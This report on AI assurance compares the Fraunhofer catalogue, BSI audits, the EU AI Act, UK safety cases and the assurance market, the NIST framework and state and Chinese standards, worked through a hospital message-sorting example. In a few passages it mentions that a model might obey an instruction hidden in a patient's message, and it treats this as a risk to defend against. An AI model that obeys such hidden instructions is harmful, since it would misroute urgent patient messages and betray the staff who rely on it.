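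Developers who choose their own targets often benefit from easy ones. The procedure offers some protection because developers define the criteria before they argue that the application meets them, and because an independent assessor can reject a weak justification. Assessors could still disagree about which figure is acceptable. One might pass a sorting service that finds 90 per cent of urgent messages, while another might insist on 97.

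### When the dimensions conflict

After working through the risk areas in a dimension, the developers collect the shortfalls and judge the residual risk against the need for protection. They then make a final assessment across all six dimensions, because a measure that helps in one can do harm in another. For example, publishing details of how a model works makes it more transparent but also helps attackers, and a more accurate model may be harder to understand.

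Assessors may accept a shortfall if it stays within reasonable limits and the developers plausibly show that a conflict between dimensions makes it unavoidable. The result is a reasoned judgement rather than a sum of points.

The hospital would face at least two such conflicts. Its nurses might want the screen to highlight the words that led the model to classify a message as urgent. But if patients learned which words those were, some would add them to routine requests to get a faster answer. To check whether the service misses more messages from people writing in a second language, the hospital would also have to record who those people are, and so hold more personal data.

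An assessor should not readily accept that a conflict is unavoidable, because a different design may remove it. For example, the hospital could show the highlighted words to nurses but not on the patients' website. It could also ask a sample of patients about their first language and delete the answers after the test.

### What the BSI's auditors attest

The German BSI assesses trustworthiness through audits of organisations. In 2021 it published the AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4), which covers machine learning services that a provider runs on its own computers for customers. AIC4 extends an older catalogue, C5, which sets minimum security requirements for all cloud services. For example, C5 requires a provider to manage risks systematically, and AIC4 adds that the provider must consider attacks specific to AI. A customer usually needs an audit report for each catalogue.

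According to the German BSI's *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services* (AIC4), an auditor examines the provider's processes and controls and describes the results in a detailed report. Customers must judge for themselves whether the service is robust, accurate and unbiased enough for a particular job, since the report alone does not show this. They also bear any residual risk. The BSI does not choose the auditors or review their reports, and nobody issues a certificate.

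If the hospital's supplier ran the language model as a cloud service, the hospital could learn from an AIC4 report how the supplier protects and manages its training data, which it could hardly find out alone. The report would not show how many urgent messages the model misses. It also would not establish whether the service is fair, because the BSI has no mandate to rule on ethical questions and AIC4 covers bias only where it affects information security. Poretschkin and colleagues object that AIC4 gives no guidance on how to judge whether a specific system has met the requirements. This is a real gap for an assessor, though the BSI deliberately leaves the final judgement to the customer.

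The BSI decided not to update AIC4 while international work on test criteria was still changing quickly. It has since published separate catalogues for AI in finance and for generative AI in public administration, which the security consultancy usd describes in *New BSI Criteria Catalogues*. In July 2026 the BSI published a community draft of a much broader text, the AI Audit and Assurance Assessment Architecture (A5), in German only. Comments closed on 31 August 2026, and organisations that prepared for the July draft should allow for changes in the final version.

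According to usd's *A5* (2026), A5 is for everyone involved with AI systems from development to use, including providers, operators and people who oversee them. The first criteria form a baseline module that applies to any technology and any use. They are therefore unlikely to include a target for something as specific as finding urgent messages, and a hospital would still need a method like Fraunhofer's to set one.

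The audit method follows C5 and is based on ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than auditing financial accounts. Under that standard, an auditor gathers evidence and independently concludes whether something meets stated criteria. C5 auditors can report only on whether controls were well designed on a given date, or also on whether they worked over a period of months. If A5 keeps that distinction, the hospital should ask for the second kind of report, because a well-designed control is of little use if nobody carries it out.

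AIC4 and A5 use the same audit method, but AIC4 deals with the information security of cloud services, while A5 is meant to cover all aspects of trustworthiness for AI systems in general. The BSI also intends A5 to help organisations meet legal requirements, which in Germany come mainly from the EU.

### What EU law requires, and from when

The EU's AI Act is legally binding, unlike the Fraunhofer catalogue and the BSI's criteria. Of the AI systems it allows on the market, it sets the strictest rules for *high-risk* ones, which could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Articles 9 to 15 set requirements for the system, such as risk management, suitable data, human oversight and accuracy. Article 9 also requires the provider to judge the residual risk acceptable. Article 17 requires the provider to have a quality management system, meaning written policies, procedures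 and responsibilities for developing and maintaining its AI.

The provider must complete a conformity assessment before putting the system on the market. DIN's *AI Conformity assessment framework*, a German standards project still in preparation, covers the two assessment routes in the Act. Either the provider checks its own system and documents, or a notified body does. A notified body is an outside organisation that a member state has authorised to carry out these assessments.

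Fraunhofer designed its catalogue with such assessments in mind. It says the resulting documents cover four points of the technical documentation that the 2021 draft of the Act required, and part of a fifth. A provider that uses the catalogue will therefore have much of the evidence ready, but following the catalogue carries no special legal weight.

European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the request of the European Commission, which reviews each one and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a high-risk system built to the standard meets the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 of the EU AI Act that the standard covers.

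The first standard written for the Act is EN 18286, which the standards bodies adopted on 12 July 2026. It sets out how to create and maintain the quality management system that Article 17 requires, and it applies to any sector. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to the tracking service Digital Policy Alert. Like an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, compliance with it is evidence about the organisation rather than any particular model. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it one of the first building blocks and lists risk management, cybersecurity and logging among the other areas that standards will cover.

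Slow progress on standards is one reason why the duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July the EU postponed them through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, whose preamble blames late standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The law firm Garrigues gives the new dates:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as education and employment;
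- **2 August 2028** for AI built into products that EU product law already regulates.

The second group includes medical devices, according to the National Law Review. The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, on a separate timetable. The Commission has not yet issued guidelines on risk and quality management for high-risk systems, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

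The hospital's deadline depends on how the law classifies the sorting service. If the service counts as an emergency patient triage system, which Annex III covers, its provider has until December 2027 and would normally carry out the conformity assessment itself. If it is a medical device that needs an outside check under device law, the later deadline applies and a notified body would examine the AI as part of that check. The Omnibus also lets the Commission lift individual AI Act duties where product law already gives equal protection.

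How the supplier describes the product can also matter. Under the Omnibus, an AI system has a *safety function* only if its supplier intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. Functions that merely save time or add convenience do not count. Suppose the sorting software were part of a larger medical product. It would meet the definition if the supplier sold it as a way to catch urgent cases, but a supplier that sold it to save nurses' time might argue that it did not.

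The Omnibus also affects the hospital's conflict between fairness and data protection. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, to find and correct bias, if this was strictly necessary and they followed strict safeguards. The amendment extends that permission to organisations that deploy such systems, so the hospital could test for bias against particular ethnic groups without depending on its supplier.

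## Why does the UK ask for an argument, and who checks it?

Developers who use the Fraunhofer catalogue work through a fixed set of dimensions and then write an argument. In the British safety case tradition, the argument is the main product, and it concerns only safety. British regulators have long required safety cases from the operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. No general law requires them for AI, so developers who write them usually do so by choice.

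The main reason to ask for an argument rather than compliance with a list of rules is that safety depends on the setting. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), gives the example of a program that looks for cancer in X-rays. How good the program must be depends partly on how closely an independent clinician checks its output, which varies between clinics. Someone writing general rules can't know this, but the people who build and use the program can, and they can explain why their version is safe enough.

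The University of York's AMLAS shows developers how to build such an argument. The government's roadmap covers who could check that argument, or any other claim about an AI system.

### What a safety case contains

A safety case for the washbasin taps in a children's ward might run as follows:

- **Claim:** The taps will not scald a child.
- **Context:** Children aged three and over use the taps, sometimes alone.
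- **Argument:** Water at 41°C or below does not scald. A valve on each tap keeps the water at or below that temperature, and shuts it off if the cold supply fails.
- **Evidence:** The hospital has the maker's test report for the valve and a plumber's monthly temperature readings.

A critic can challenge any of these parts. The plumber's thermometer may read too low, which would undermine the evidence. Even accurate readings don't show what the valve does when the cold supply fails, so that step of the argument depends entirely on the maker's report. If the hospital starts using the ward for newborns, the context no longer applies. The claim may be too narrow, because lukewarm water can let dangerous bacteria grow in the pipes without scalding anyone.

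Developers who follow AMLAS draw their argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of symbols for safety cases. In the diagram, they mark the assumptions that the argument relies on without proof and justify their choices of method. They use small black squares, called *assurance claim points*, to show where a reader needs further grounds for confidence, for example that the training data was good enough. An assessor can start with these marks, but must also look for assumptions that the developers did not notice making.

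### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS divides the safety work into six stages that run alongside development. At each stage, developers fill in a template argument, and the completed templates together form the safety case for the learned component. If a later stage reveals a problem, the developers return to an earlier stage. The process yields 34 pieces of safety evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which presents a safety case for the pedestrian detector in a car's automatic braking system.

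| Stage | What the team does | What it must produce, besides the argument |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decides which of the whole system's safety requirements the learned component must meet | A list of safety requirements for the component |
| 2. Safety requirements | Turns that list into targets that someone can measure | Targets for performance and robustness, and the results of a review or simulation that checks them |
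| 3. Data | Specifies, collects and checks the data | Justified data requirements, three separate datasets, a log of decisions and the results of the checks |
| 4. Model learning | Trains several models and chooses one | The model, a log of decisions and internal test results |
| 5. Verification | Tests the chosen model independently of its developers | Results for every safety requirement, and a log of how the testers kept their data hidden |
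| 6. Deployment | Connects the model to the rest of the system and tests them together | A log of errors and the results of tests in realistic scenarios |

The step from stage 1 to stage 2 is easy to get wrong. In one of the York examples, a self-driving car must identify pedestrians at or near a crossing, in their correct position, from 50 metres away. That requirement would apply to any technology, but for the learned component engineers turn it into figures, such as placing a feature within five pixels of its true position and detecting people with an accuracy of at least 0.93. A model could meet both figures and still miss a child who runs into the road. Hawkins and colleagues call the difference between what people intend and what they specify a "semantic gap", and they ask developers to justify how they bridged it.

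The data must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. The labels must be accurate too. In a study of retinal images that the York guidance cites, a model made 30 per cent fewer errors after three specialists settled the labels by adjudication instead of majority vote. The hospital's developers might see a similar benefit if nurses discussed the messages they disagreed about. Unlike AIST, which has a pair-wise criterion, AMLAS has no fixed rule for how many combinations of conditions the data must cover. Developers look for gaps in the data and explain why each one does not make the system unsafe.

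Developers use one dataset to build the model and another for their own tests. A third set, which the developers must never see, is for verification. The people who collect it look for realistic ways to make the model fail, such as an urgent symptom in the last line of a long complaint about parking. If the developers knew about that message, they could train the model to handle it without fixing the general fault. The greater the danger, the more independent the testers should be, from using separate data to belonging to a separate team or organisation.

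Verification can use tests, mathematical proof or both. A correct proof may still give users little information. For example, engineers can sometimes prove that a model will classify a particular picture the same way if no pixel changes by more than a small amount, but this does not show how well the model classifies pictures taken in the rain.

At the deployment stage, the team predicts the model's errors and designs the rest of the system to cope with them. It also monitors the assumptions behind the argument. For example, if engineers have tested a pedestrian detector only in daylight, the car should measure the light and return control to the driver at dusk. A new system can also run for a trial period while people continue to make the decisions. At the hospital, nurses could keep reading every message in order for three months while the developers compared the model's labels with theirs.

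AMLAS is mainly for models that learn from labelled examples and then stay fixed, so it suits the sorting service. It covers only the learned component. Its users assume that the safety requirements for the whole system, including how much risk is acceptable, are already right, and a separate safety case has to defend that assumption.

### A safety case for the hospital

The hospital can reuse its earlier targets: at most ten urgent messages a year left unread until a later day, with the model finding 95 per cent and the evening check catching 80 per cent of the rest. An AMLAS argument divides the top claim into one claim about development and one about deployment:

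- **Top claim:** The sorting model meets its safety requirements for messages that patients and carers send through the hospital's web form, provided that nurses open the urgent pile first and skim the routine pile every evening.
- **Development claim:** The fine-tuned model puts at least 95 per cent of urgent messages in the urgent pile, including those with spelling mistakes and those from people writing in a second language.
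- **Deployment claim:** The model continues to meet this target after the hospital connects it to the web form and the nurses' screen, and staff will notice and respond if it stops doing so.

The evidence for the development claim would be a test on hidden messages. If the model found 194 of 200 urgent ones, it would score 97 per cent, but its true rate could plausibly be as low as 94 per cent. An assessor could reasonably reject the claim on that basis. If the model found 970 of 1,000, the lowest plausible rate would rise to nearly 96 per cent. But 1,000 urgent messages are a year's supply, and the developers could not use any of them for fine-tuning.

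The deployment claim looks harder to defend. If a nurse read a random sample of 500 messages from the routine pile each month, the sample would contain an urgent message only about every other month. If the model began to miss twice as many, the average would rise to one a month, and staff could take a long time to notice. The evening check is more informative because it should turn up three or four urgent messages a month, but a drop in that number could mean either that the model has improved or that the nurses have stopped looking carefully.

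The second possibility also threatens the top claim. Hawkins and colleagues warn developers to allow for automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. If the nurses began to find only 60 per cent of the missed messages, 20 a year would stay unread, which is twice the limit.

The argument also does not show that ten is acceptable. The hospital would have to justify that number separately, perhaps under the British rule that risk must be as low as reasonably practicable.

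### From a single component to general-purpose AI

An AMLAS argument depends on knowing how a system will be used, and the maker of a foundation model does not know this. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes a wider structure for both narrow and general-purpose systems. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A *balanced* argument considers safety together with other ethical concerns, such as privacy and fairness. An *integrated* one connects the technical evidence with the social and ethical reasoning, so that a reader can trace how each part supports the whole. A *grounded* one follows established safety practice, which includes paying attention to context and matching effort to the risk.

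The York team also wants developers of general-purpose models to consider dangerous behaviour that emerges from a model's abilities, even if nobody asked for it. For the hospital, this would mean examining what the bought-in model can do besides sorting. For example, it might obey an instruction hidden in a message. The hospital's output filter can deal with much of this, but the model's maker cannot count on every customer having one.

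The maker of a foundation model may therefore need a different kind of claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes claims that assert safety directly, claims that hold only under certain constraints, and claims based on the system's capabilities. The hospital's top claim depends on two constraints, the web form and the nurses' routine. The maker might instead argue that its model lacks the ability to cause a particular harm. That claim would hold across many uses, but the maker would have to retest it whenever the model became more capable.

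### The market for outside checks

An argument gives little assurance if only the people who wrote it have read it. AMLAS calls for independent verification but does not provide an outside assessor. The government hopes a market will supply assessors.

In its roadmap of September 2025, the UK government counts more than 524 companies in the AI assurance market. They contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024 and employed an estimated 12,500 people. The number of firms depends on the definition, since the roadmap also gives an estimate of 161 UK-based assurance firms, and only about 80 companies specialise in the work. The government thinks the market could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removes the barriers to using AI. The market would have to grow by about 30 per cent a year for 11 years to reach that size.

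Outside assessors make up a fairly small part of this market, and the roadmap names four obstacles to their growth:

- **Quality.** Customers struggle to tell good services from bad ones. Certificates in AI assurance exist, but no organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service, issues one. The government also cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38 per cent of AI governance tools may use harmful metrics.
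- **Skills.** Assessors need to know about machine learning, law, governance and standards, and few people know all four. Firms mostly train their own staff.
- **Access to information.** Developers may hold back training data or details of a model to protect trade secrets, or because they do not know what an assessor needs.
- **Innovation.** New kinds of AI need new tests, but investors have little incentive to pay for them, and developers and assessors have few places to work on them together.

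The third obstacle would affect the hospital directly, because only the foundation model's maker knows what data was used to train it. One possible remedy is a secure computing environment where an assessor can test a model without taking a copy. The AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI, has tried this with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

To raise the quality of the assessors' work, the government considered three policies:

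| Policy | What receives the credential | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional credentials | An individual assessor | Customers can see that a firm employs qualified people | The training courses and the limits of the profession are still unclear |
| Certified methods | A procedure, such as a test for bias | Different firms work in a consistent way | Certification is slow and costly, and experts do not yet agree on the best methods |
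| Accredited firms | The assurance firm | Customers can rely on a check by UKAS | Few suitable standards exist |

The government chose to start with professional credentials because it considers the market too young for the alternatives. Certifying a method now could suggest a consensus that does not exist, and would make the method harder to improve. The roadmap also cites the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products. Approval under that scheme takes six months to a year on average, and the cost has put many firms off. The government also thinks it is too early to set up a professional regulator. It wants a code of ethics and a description of the necessary skills first, and suggests auditors as the first group to certify.

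The roadmap does not cover certification of AI products, so it could give the hospital a better-qualified assessor but not an official certificate that the sorting service is safe.

### What has come of the plan so far

The government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. BCS, the professional body for IT, leads it. The other members include UKAS, the British Standards Institution, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research institute that has criticised current assurance practice. According to BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*, the consortium's first-year tasks are to develop a skills framework, a voluntary code of ethics with a registration process, and requirements for access to information. It will also make recommendations on data standards and on how the profession should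 grow.

None of the three main products was ready by September 2026. *One year on* (2026), a programme by the technology trade association techUK for a meeting that month, describes the code, the skills framework and the map of information needs as under way. The National Physical Laboratory had launched a Centre for AI Measurement to develop common measures so that customers can compare assessors' results. The roadmap also promised an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, with a first round in spring 2026, but techUK was still describing the fund as about to open.

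Work on accrediting firms started earlier. UKAS has been running a pilot for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. In September 2025, seven certification bodies were close to completing it and another 12 had applications in progress. UKAS staff were watching the certifiers at work in the UK, the US, China and India. This should make the certificates more reliable, but UKAS is still several steps removed from the AI system, because it checks the certifier, the certifier checks how a company manages its work, and the company checks its own model.

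### Can an assessor be strict with a paying client?

An assessor has a reason to be lenient if its client can choose another firm next year. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a study based on interviews with 15 practitioners and experts, calls an assessment *second-party* if the assessor has a contract with the organisation it assesses, and *third-party* only if the assessor has no such contract, for example because a government appointed it. By that definition, much of what the British government calls third-party assurance is second-party.

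Companies can also decide not to buy assurance. Two of the interviewees saw too little incentive for it without regulation and legal liability, and demand for outside assessments has lagged behind supply. Companies that do buy an assessment may learn little from it. One auditor complained that a company could meet some criteria in ISO/IEC 42001 with very little work or an enormous amount. Groves and colleagues also cite the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company fitted diesel cars with software that reduced their emissions only during official tests. They conclude that assurance needs enforcement. In 2026, the Ada Lovelace Institute warned that many approaches to AI governance still depend on self-assessment and voluntary disclosure, according to Think Digital Partners' *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (2026).

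The government's answer is to make assessors more professional. It does not propose to make assessments compulsory or to change who pays for them. The consortium's code of ethics is supposed to set standards for independence and accountability, and a public register would probably show who has agreed to follow it. ICAEW, the accountants' body, welcomed this emphasis, according to its *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025). Supporters also expect pressure from customers. Investors, insurers and purchasing departments increasingly ask for evidence of assurance, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), and people who stand to lose money have good reason to prefer a strict assessor.

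The comparison with accountants both helps and hurts the government's case. Companies pay their financial auditors too, so payment alone does not make scrutiny worthless. But the law requires many companies to have an audit, and regulators can punish auditors for poor work. An AI assessor who broke a voluntary code might lose a place on the register but continue trading, and a developer who disliked a draft report could cancel the work. The current plan therefore seems more likely to make assessors competent than independent.

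The hospital could avoid part of the problem by hiring the assessor itself. The assessor would then have no contract with the supplier, and the hospital would have good reason to want an honest report because a lenient one could harm its patients. The hospital would need to secure the assessor's access to the model and test data in the purchase contract, while the supplier still wanted the sale. Many buyers may not realise that they need to ask. In a British survey that Groves and colleagues cite, 53 per cent of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools must have a certificate before they go on sale.

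## What does the US NIST framework ask for, and what does it leave to the organisation?

The NIST AI Risk Management Framework is for managers whose organisation may run dozens of AI systems, whereas a British safety case covers one. Because NIST wrote the framework for organisations of any size, in any sector and for any use of AI, it lists results to reach and leaves most of the methods and all of the numbers to its users.

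The central part, which NIST's *AI RMF Core* sets out in full, divides the work into four functions:

- *Govern* covers the policies, responsibilities and training for managing AI risk across the organisation.
- *Map* covers what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong.
- *Measure* covers how the organisation tests and tracks those risks.
- *Manage* covers what it does about them, including whether it uses the system at all.

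The functions contain 72 subcategories, each a short statement of a result. An organisation may pick only some of them, and NIST does not intend them as a checklist. Most users should put Govern in place first and begin work on a particular system with Map, then go back and forth between the functions as they learn more. A companion Playbook suggests more detailed actions, which are also voluntary.

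### One result from each function

Under Govern 1.3, an organisation has a procedure to decide how much risk management each system needs, based on the organisation's risk tolerance. The hospital might sort its AI systems into two classes. A program that predicts when the lifts will break down would need a short form signed by the head of maintenance, while the message-sorting service would need a full assessment every year. The hospital would keep the procedure, a list of its AI systems and the reason for each system's class. AIST gives developers a table of seven levels for this step. NIST has no such table, so another hospital could put the same service in the lighter class and still meet Govern 1.3.

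Map 5.1 calls for an estimate of the likelihood and size of each good or bad effect the organisation has identified. The estimate can draw on similar systems, public reports of incidents, or comments from people outside the development team. The hospital would record an estimate that ten urgent messages a year will stay unread until a later day, and note that such a delay could kill a patient with an infected wound. It would also record the benefit to patients who hear from a nurse sooner. NIST sets no scale for severity and no minimum standard of evidence, so the managers must decide whether figures from another hospital are good enough.

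Measure 2.6 is more demanding. The organisation must demonstrate that the system is safe, that its residual risk is within the risk tolerance, and that it can fail safely, particularly when used beyond its limits. The hospital would test the model on freshly labelled messages and on messages in languages absent from its training data. It would also disconnect the server to check that nurses then get an unsorted list instead of an empty urgent pile. It would keep the test messages, the scores and a record of how long staff took to notice the failure. NIST does not say how large the test should be or how often to repeat it. A hospital that tolerated ten unread urgent messages a year and one that tolerated 100 could both meet Measure 2.6.

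Under Manage 1.1, someone decides whether the system achieves its purpose and whether development or use should go ahead. The medical director might approve the sorting service for six months, on condition that nurses keep up their evening check. The hospital would file the decision with the evidence, the conditions and the date of the next review. Manage 2.1 adds a comparison with non-AI alternatives, such as paying another nurse to read messages. NIST does not specify what would justify a refusal, except for the most serious dangers.

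### The other open questions

None of the 72 subcategories contains a number. Besides the four gaps above, the hospital would have to supply its own answer at each of these points:

| Subcategory | What NIST wants in place | What the hospital must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Govern 1.5 | Periodic reviews of risk management | How often to hold them |
| Govern 3.2 | Defined roles for people and AI | Whether a nurse confirms every label or only skims the routine pile |
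| Govern 6.2 | A fallback for failures in a supplier's high-risk AI | Whether the bought-in model counts as high-risk |
| Map 1.5 | A documented risk tolerance | How many urgent messages may go unread |
| Measure 1.1 | Metrics for the most significant risks, and a note of any risk left unmeasured | Whether to measure how far nurses over-trust the piles |
| Measure 1.3 | Assessment by insiders who did not build the system, by independent assessors, or by both | Whether to pay for an outside assessor |
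| Measure 2.5 | A demonstration that the system is valid and reliable | What share of urgent messages the model must find |
| Measure 2.11 | An evaluation of fairness and bias | Which groups to compare, and how large a gap is acceptable |
| Manage 1.3 | A planned response to each high-priority risk | Whether to reduce, transfer, avoid or accept it |
| Manage 2.4 | A way to switch off a system that departs from its intended use | What error rate triggers this, and who gives the order |
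| Manage 3.2 | Monitoring of pre-trained models | Which changes to the bought-in model call for new tests |
| Manage 4.3 | Communication of incidents to the people affected | Which missed messages count as incidents |

Most of these gaps are deliberate. In the 2023 framework, NIST leaves the choice of metrics and exact thresholds to human judgement. It also notes that analysis can reveal a conflict, such as one between accuracy and privacy, without showing how to resolve it. Working through the list would help a hospital a good deal if it had never asked who may switch the service off, but a hospital that wanted to approve the service anyway could write down a weak answer to every question. NIST concedes that using the framework will not by itself give an organisation the right incentives.

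The last row hides a further problem, because the hospital may not know about an incident that began with its supplier. If the supplier changes the model and it starts to miss messages, who has to warn whom? NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, with more than 400 participants. The bulletin announcing the results, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists the division of responsibilities between model developers, deployers and users among the matters that still need work. ("SI" is short for "super intelligence".)

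### How a profile adapts the framework

A *profile* applies the general framework to a whole sector or technology. It might cover all financial lending or all large language models. In slides on the framework, Dunietz of NIST contrasts this with a single use case, such as one bank's use of facial recognition to register new customers.

NIST released its Generative AI Profile, NIST AI 600-1, on 26 July 2024. The profile describes 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, and lists suggested actions under the framework's subcategories. A manager can look under the subcategories on suppliers, for example, to find suggested actions for a bought-in language model. One of the 12 risks is confabulation, the profile's term for false but confidently worded output. This matters less at the hospital than for a chatbot, because the sorting service produces only a label. Risks from other companies'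 components matter more. The profile makes relevant risks and actions quicker to find, but the hospital still chooses among them according to its own priorities.

The next profile is for critical infrastructure, which in the US includes healthcare. According to *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), NIST plans for the profile to guide operators towards particular risk management practices, then help them explain their requirements to developers and suppliers. It will cover needs that a general framework can treat only lightly, such as *deterministic* behaviour, where the same input always gives the same output, and *graceful degradation*, where a system in difficulty loses performance gradually and alerts its supervisors. One example is a diagnostic assistant that gives reasons an auditor can trace, with the help of an "AI bill of materials", a list of its components.

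A profile like this could help the hospital write its purchase contract, for instance by requiring that the same message always gets the same label and that the supplier lists every component. But the concept note, dated 7 April 2026, is only a plan and an invitation to contribute. It contains no requirements the hospital could use yet.

### NIST's work on measurement

The Measure function calls for an organisation to test its systems but does not explain how to design a good test. The 2023 framework acknowledges that experts do not agree on reliable ways to measure AI risk, that people can game a metric, and that laboratory results may differ from those in real use. A system that replaces human work also needs a human baseline for comparison, which is hard to establish because people and machines do a task differently.

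The NIST programme that led work on the framework also covers these problems, with testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) as one of its five main areas. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, while validation checks whether it suits its intended use. NIST says the programme's mission includes providing measurement science and guidance on testing. The agency took comments on a draft *TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* until 6 October 2026.

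NIST also runs its own tests. In July 2026 it introduced the AI Technology Evaluation, which grades models in selected areas on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Like the hidden test set in AMLAS, exclusive data stops developers from training a model to pass the test.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft dated 24 November and open for comment until 22 February, deals with a different kind of measurement. *Uplift* is the difference between what people can do with an AI system and what they could do without it. At the hospital, an evaluator could compare nurses who use the sorting service with nurses who read messages in order of arrival. If the average wait for an urgent reply fell from six hours to one, that would be a large benefit that the model's accuracy score alone would not show. But the ten patients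 whose messages stayed unread until a later day might have waited longer than they would have under the old system, so the evaluator should report more than the average.

The management framework and the measurement guidance would therefore help different people at the hospital. Under Measure 2.1, managers make sure that someone documents the test messages, metrics and tools. A well-documented test on 20 easy messages would satisfy that wording. The evaluators need guidance on measurement to see why that test is poor and how to design a better one. The hospital would still have to set the pass mark for a well-designed test.

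The hospital also cannot rely on a single security test before launch. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the reasoning of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. NIST says the proof supports monitoring and updating AI security continuously. The hospital would therefore need to keep looking for new ways a message could manipulate the model after the service has passed its first security test.

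### Where the revision stands

Version 1.0 of the framework is still current as of December 2026. NIST says on its *AI RMF 1.0* page that it is revising the framework, but gives no date for the new version.

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House ordered the removal of references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. This would change little in the four functions. The clearest target is the heading of Govern 3, which gives priority to "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility". Govern 3.1 and Map 1.2 also refer to demographic diversity. The Core does not mention misinformation or climate change by name, although Measure 2.12 covers the environmental impact of training a model. The subcategory on fairness and bias uses none of the listed terms, so the hospital's test for patients who write in a second language could stay the same.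 If NIST deleted the whole of Govern 3, it would need to move Govern 3.2, a useful subcategory on who oversees an AI system and how.

NIST could also make larger changes at the same time. The version number should roughly indicate their extent, because under NIST's rules a minor revision would become 1.1 and a major one 2.0. Separately, NIST promised in the 2023 text to hold a review with formal input from the AI community by 2028.

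### How state law can give a voluntary text legal weight

The framework is voluntary, but a state can reward organisations that follow it, as Colorado tried to do in its AI Act of 2024. Colorado General Assembly's *Colorado 2024 SB205 Amended* (2024) provided an affirmative defence, a legal argument that protects a defendant even if the accusation is otherwise sound, for companies that follow a recognised AI risk management framework. The Act also required organisations that used AI for important decisions about people to take "reasonable care". They could demonstrate this with a risk management programme consistent with the NIST framework, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

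These duties never came into force. They were due to start on 30 June 2026, but a federal court suspended enforcement in April, during a lawsuit that the US Department of Justice and the AI company xAI had joined (Illinois Lawyer Now, *The Colorado AI Act Everyone Was Preparing For No Longer Exists*, 2026). On 14 May the governor signed a replacement that drops the duty of care, the compulsory risk management programme and the affirmative defences, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*.

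The new law focuses on transparency, documentation and consumers' rights where automated tools "materially influence" important decisions. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), it takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's legal challenge delays it. The law covers healthcare, among other areas. If the hospital were in Colorado, it would have to work out whether the order in which nurses read messages materially influences a decision about care. Its NIST paperwork might help with the documentation but would no longer give it a special defence.

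Texas has a narrower rule. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, protects a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. Because the law refers to the latest version, NIST can change what this defence requires by revising the profile.

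A NIST text can also become influential without a statute. The agency has drafted a Cyber AI Profile, which adapts its older Cybersecurity Framework rather than the AI RMF. Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* (2026) predicts that regulators and plaintiffs may use the profile to judge whether a company's precautions were reasonable, although it is not binding. The same could happen with the AI RMF. A patient's lawyer could ask why the hospital had no plan for switching the service off, since the framework lists one. It would be harder to argue from the framework that ten unread messages a year were too many, because it leaves the hospital to set its own limit.

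## What must a generative AI service pass in China?

China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025 sets many of the numbers that NIST leaves entirely to the organisation, including the share of a model's answers that must be free of listed risks. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and applies to services that generate text, pictures, audio or video for the public. The standard's drafters came from government institutes, universities and companies that must meet it themselves, such as Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated the full standard into English as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026).

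The Chinese word *anquan* in the title can mean safety or security. The official English title uses "security", while CSET prefers "safety" because the text deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems. Much of the standard concerns political speech, which neither translation conveys.

### Why a recommended standard carries weight

China labels compulsory national standards "GB" and recommended ones "GB/T" (Geopolitechs, *What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety?*, 2024). A company therefore does not break the law just by departing from GB/T 45654-2025, but the rules behind it are binding. China's 2023 regulation on generative AI, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (English text from AGORA, 2023), applies to all generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service has "public opinion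 properties or the capacity for social mobilization", its provider must also carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. The standard explains how to do this assessment, which the regulation does not. The standard's introduction lists filing, registration and testing among the work it supports.

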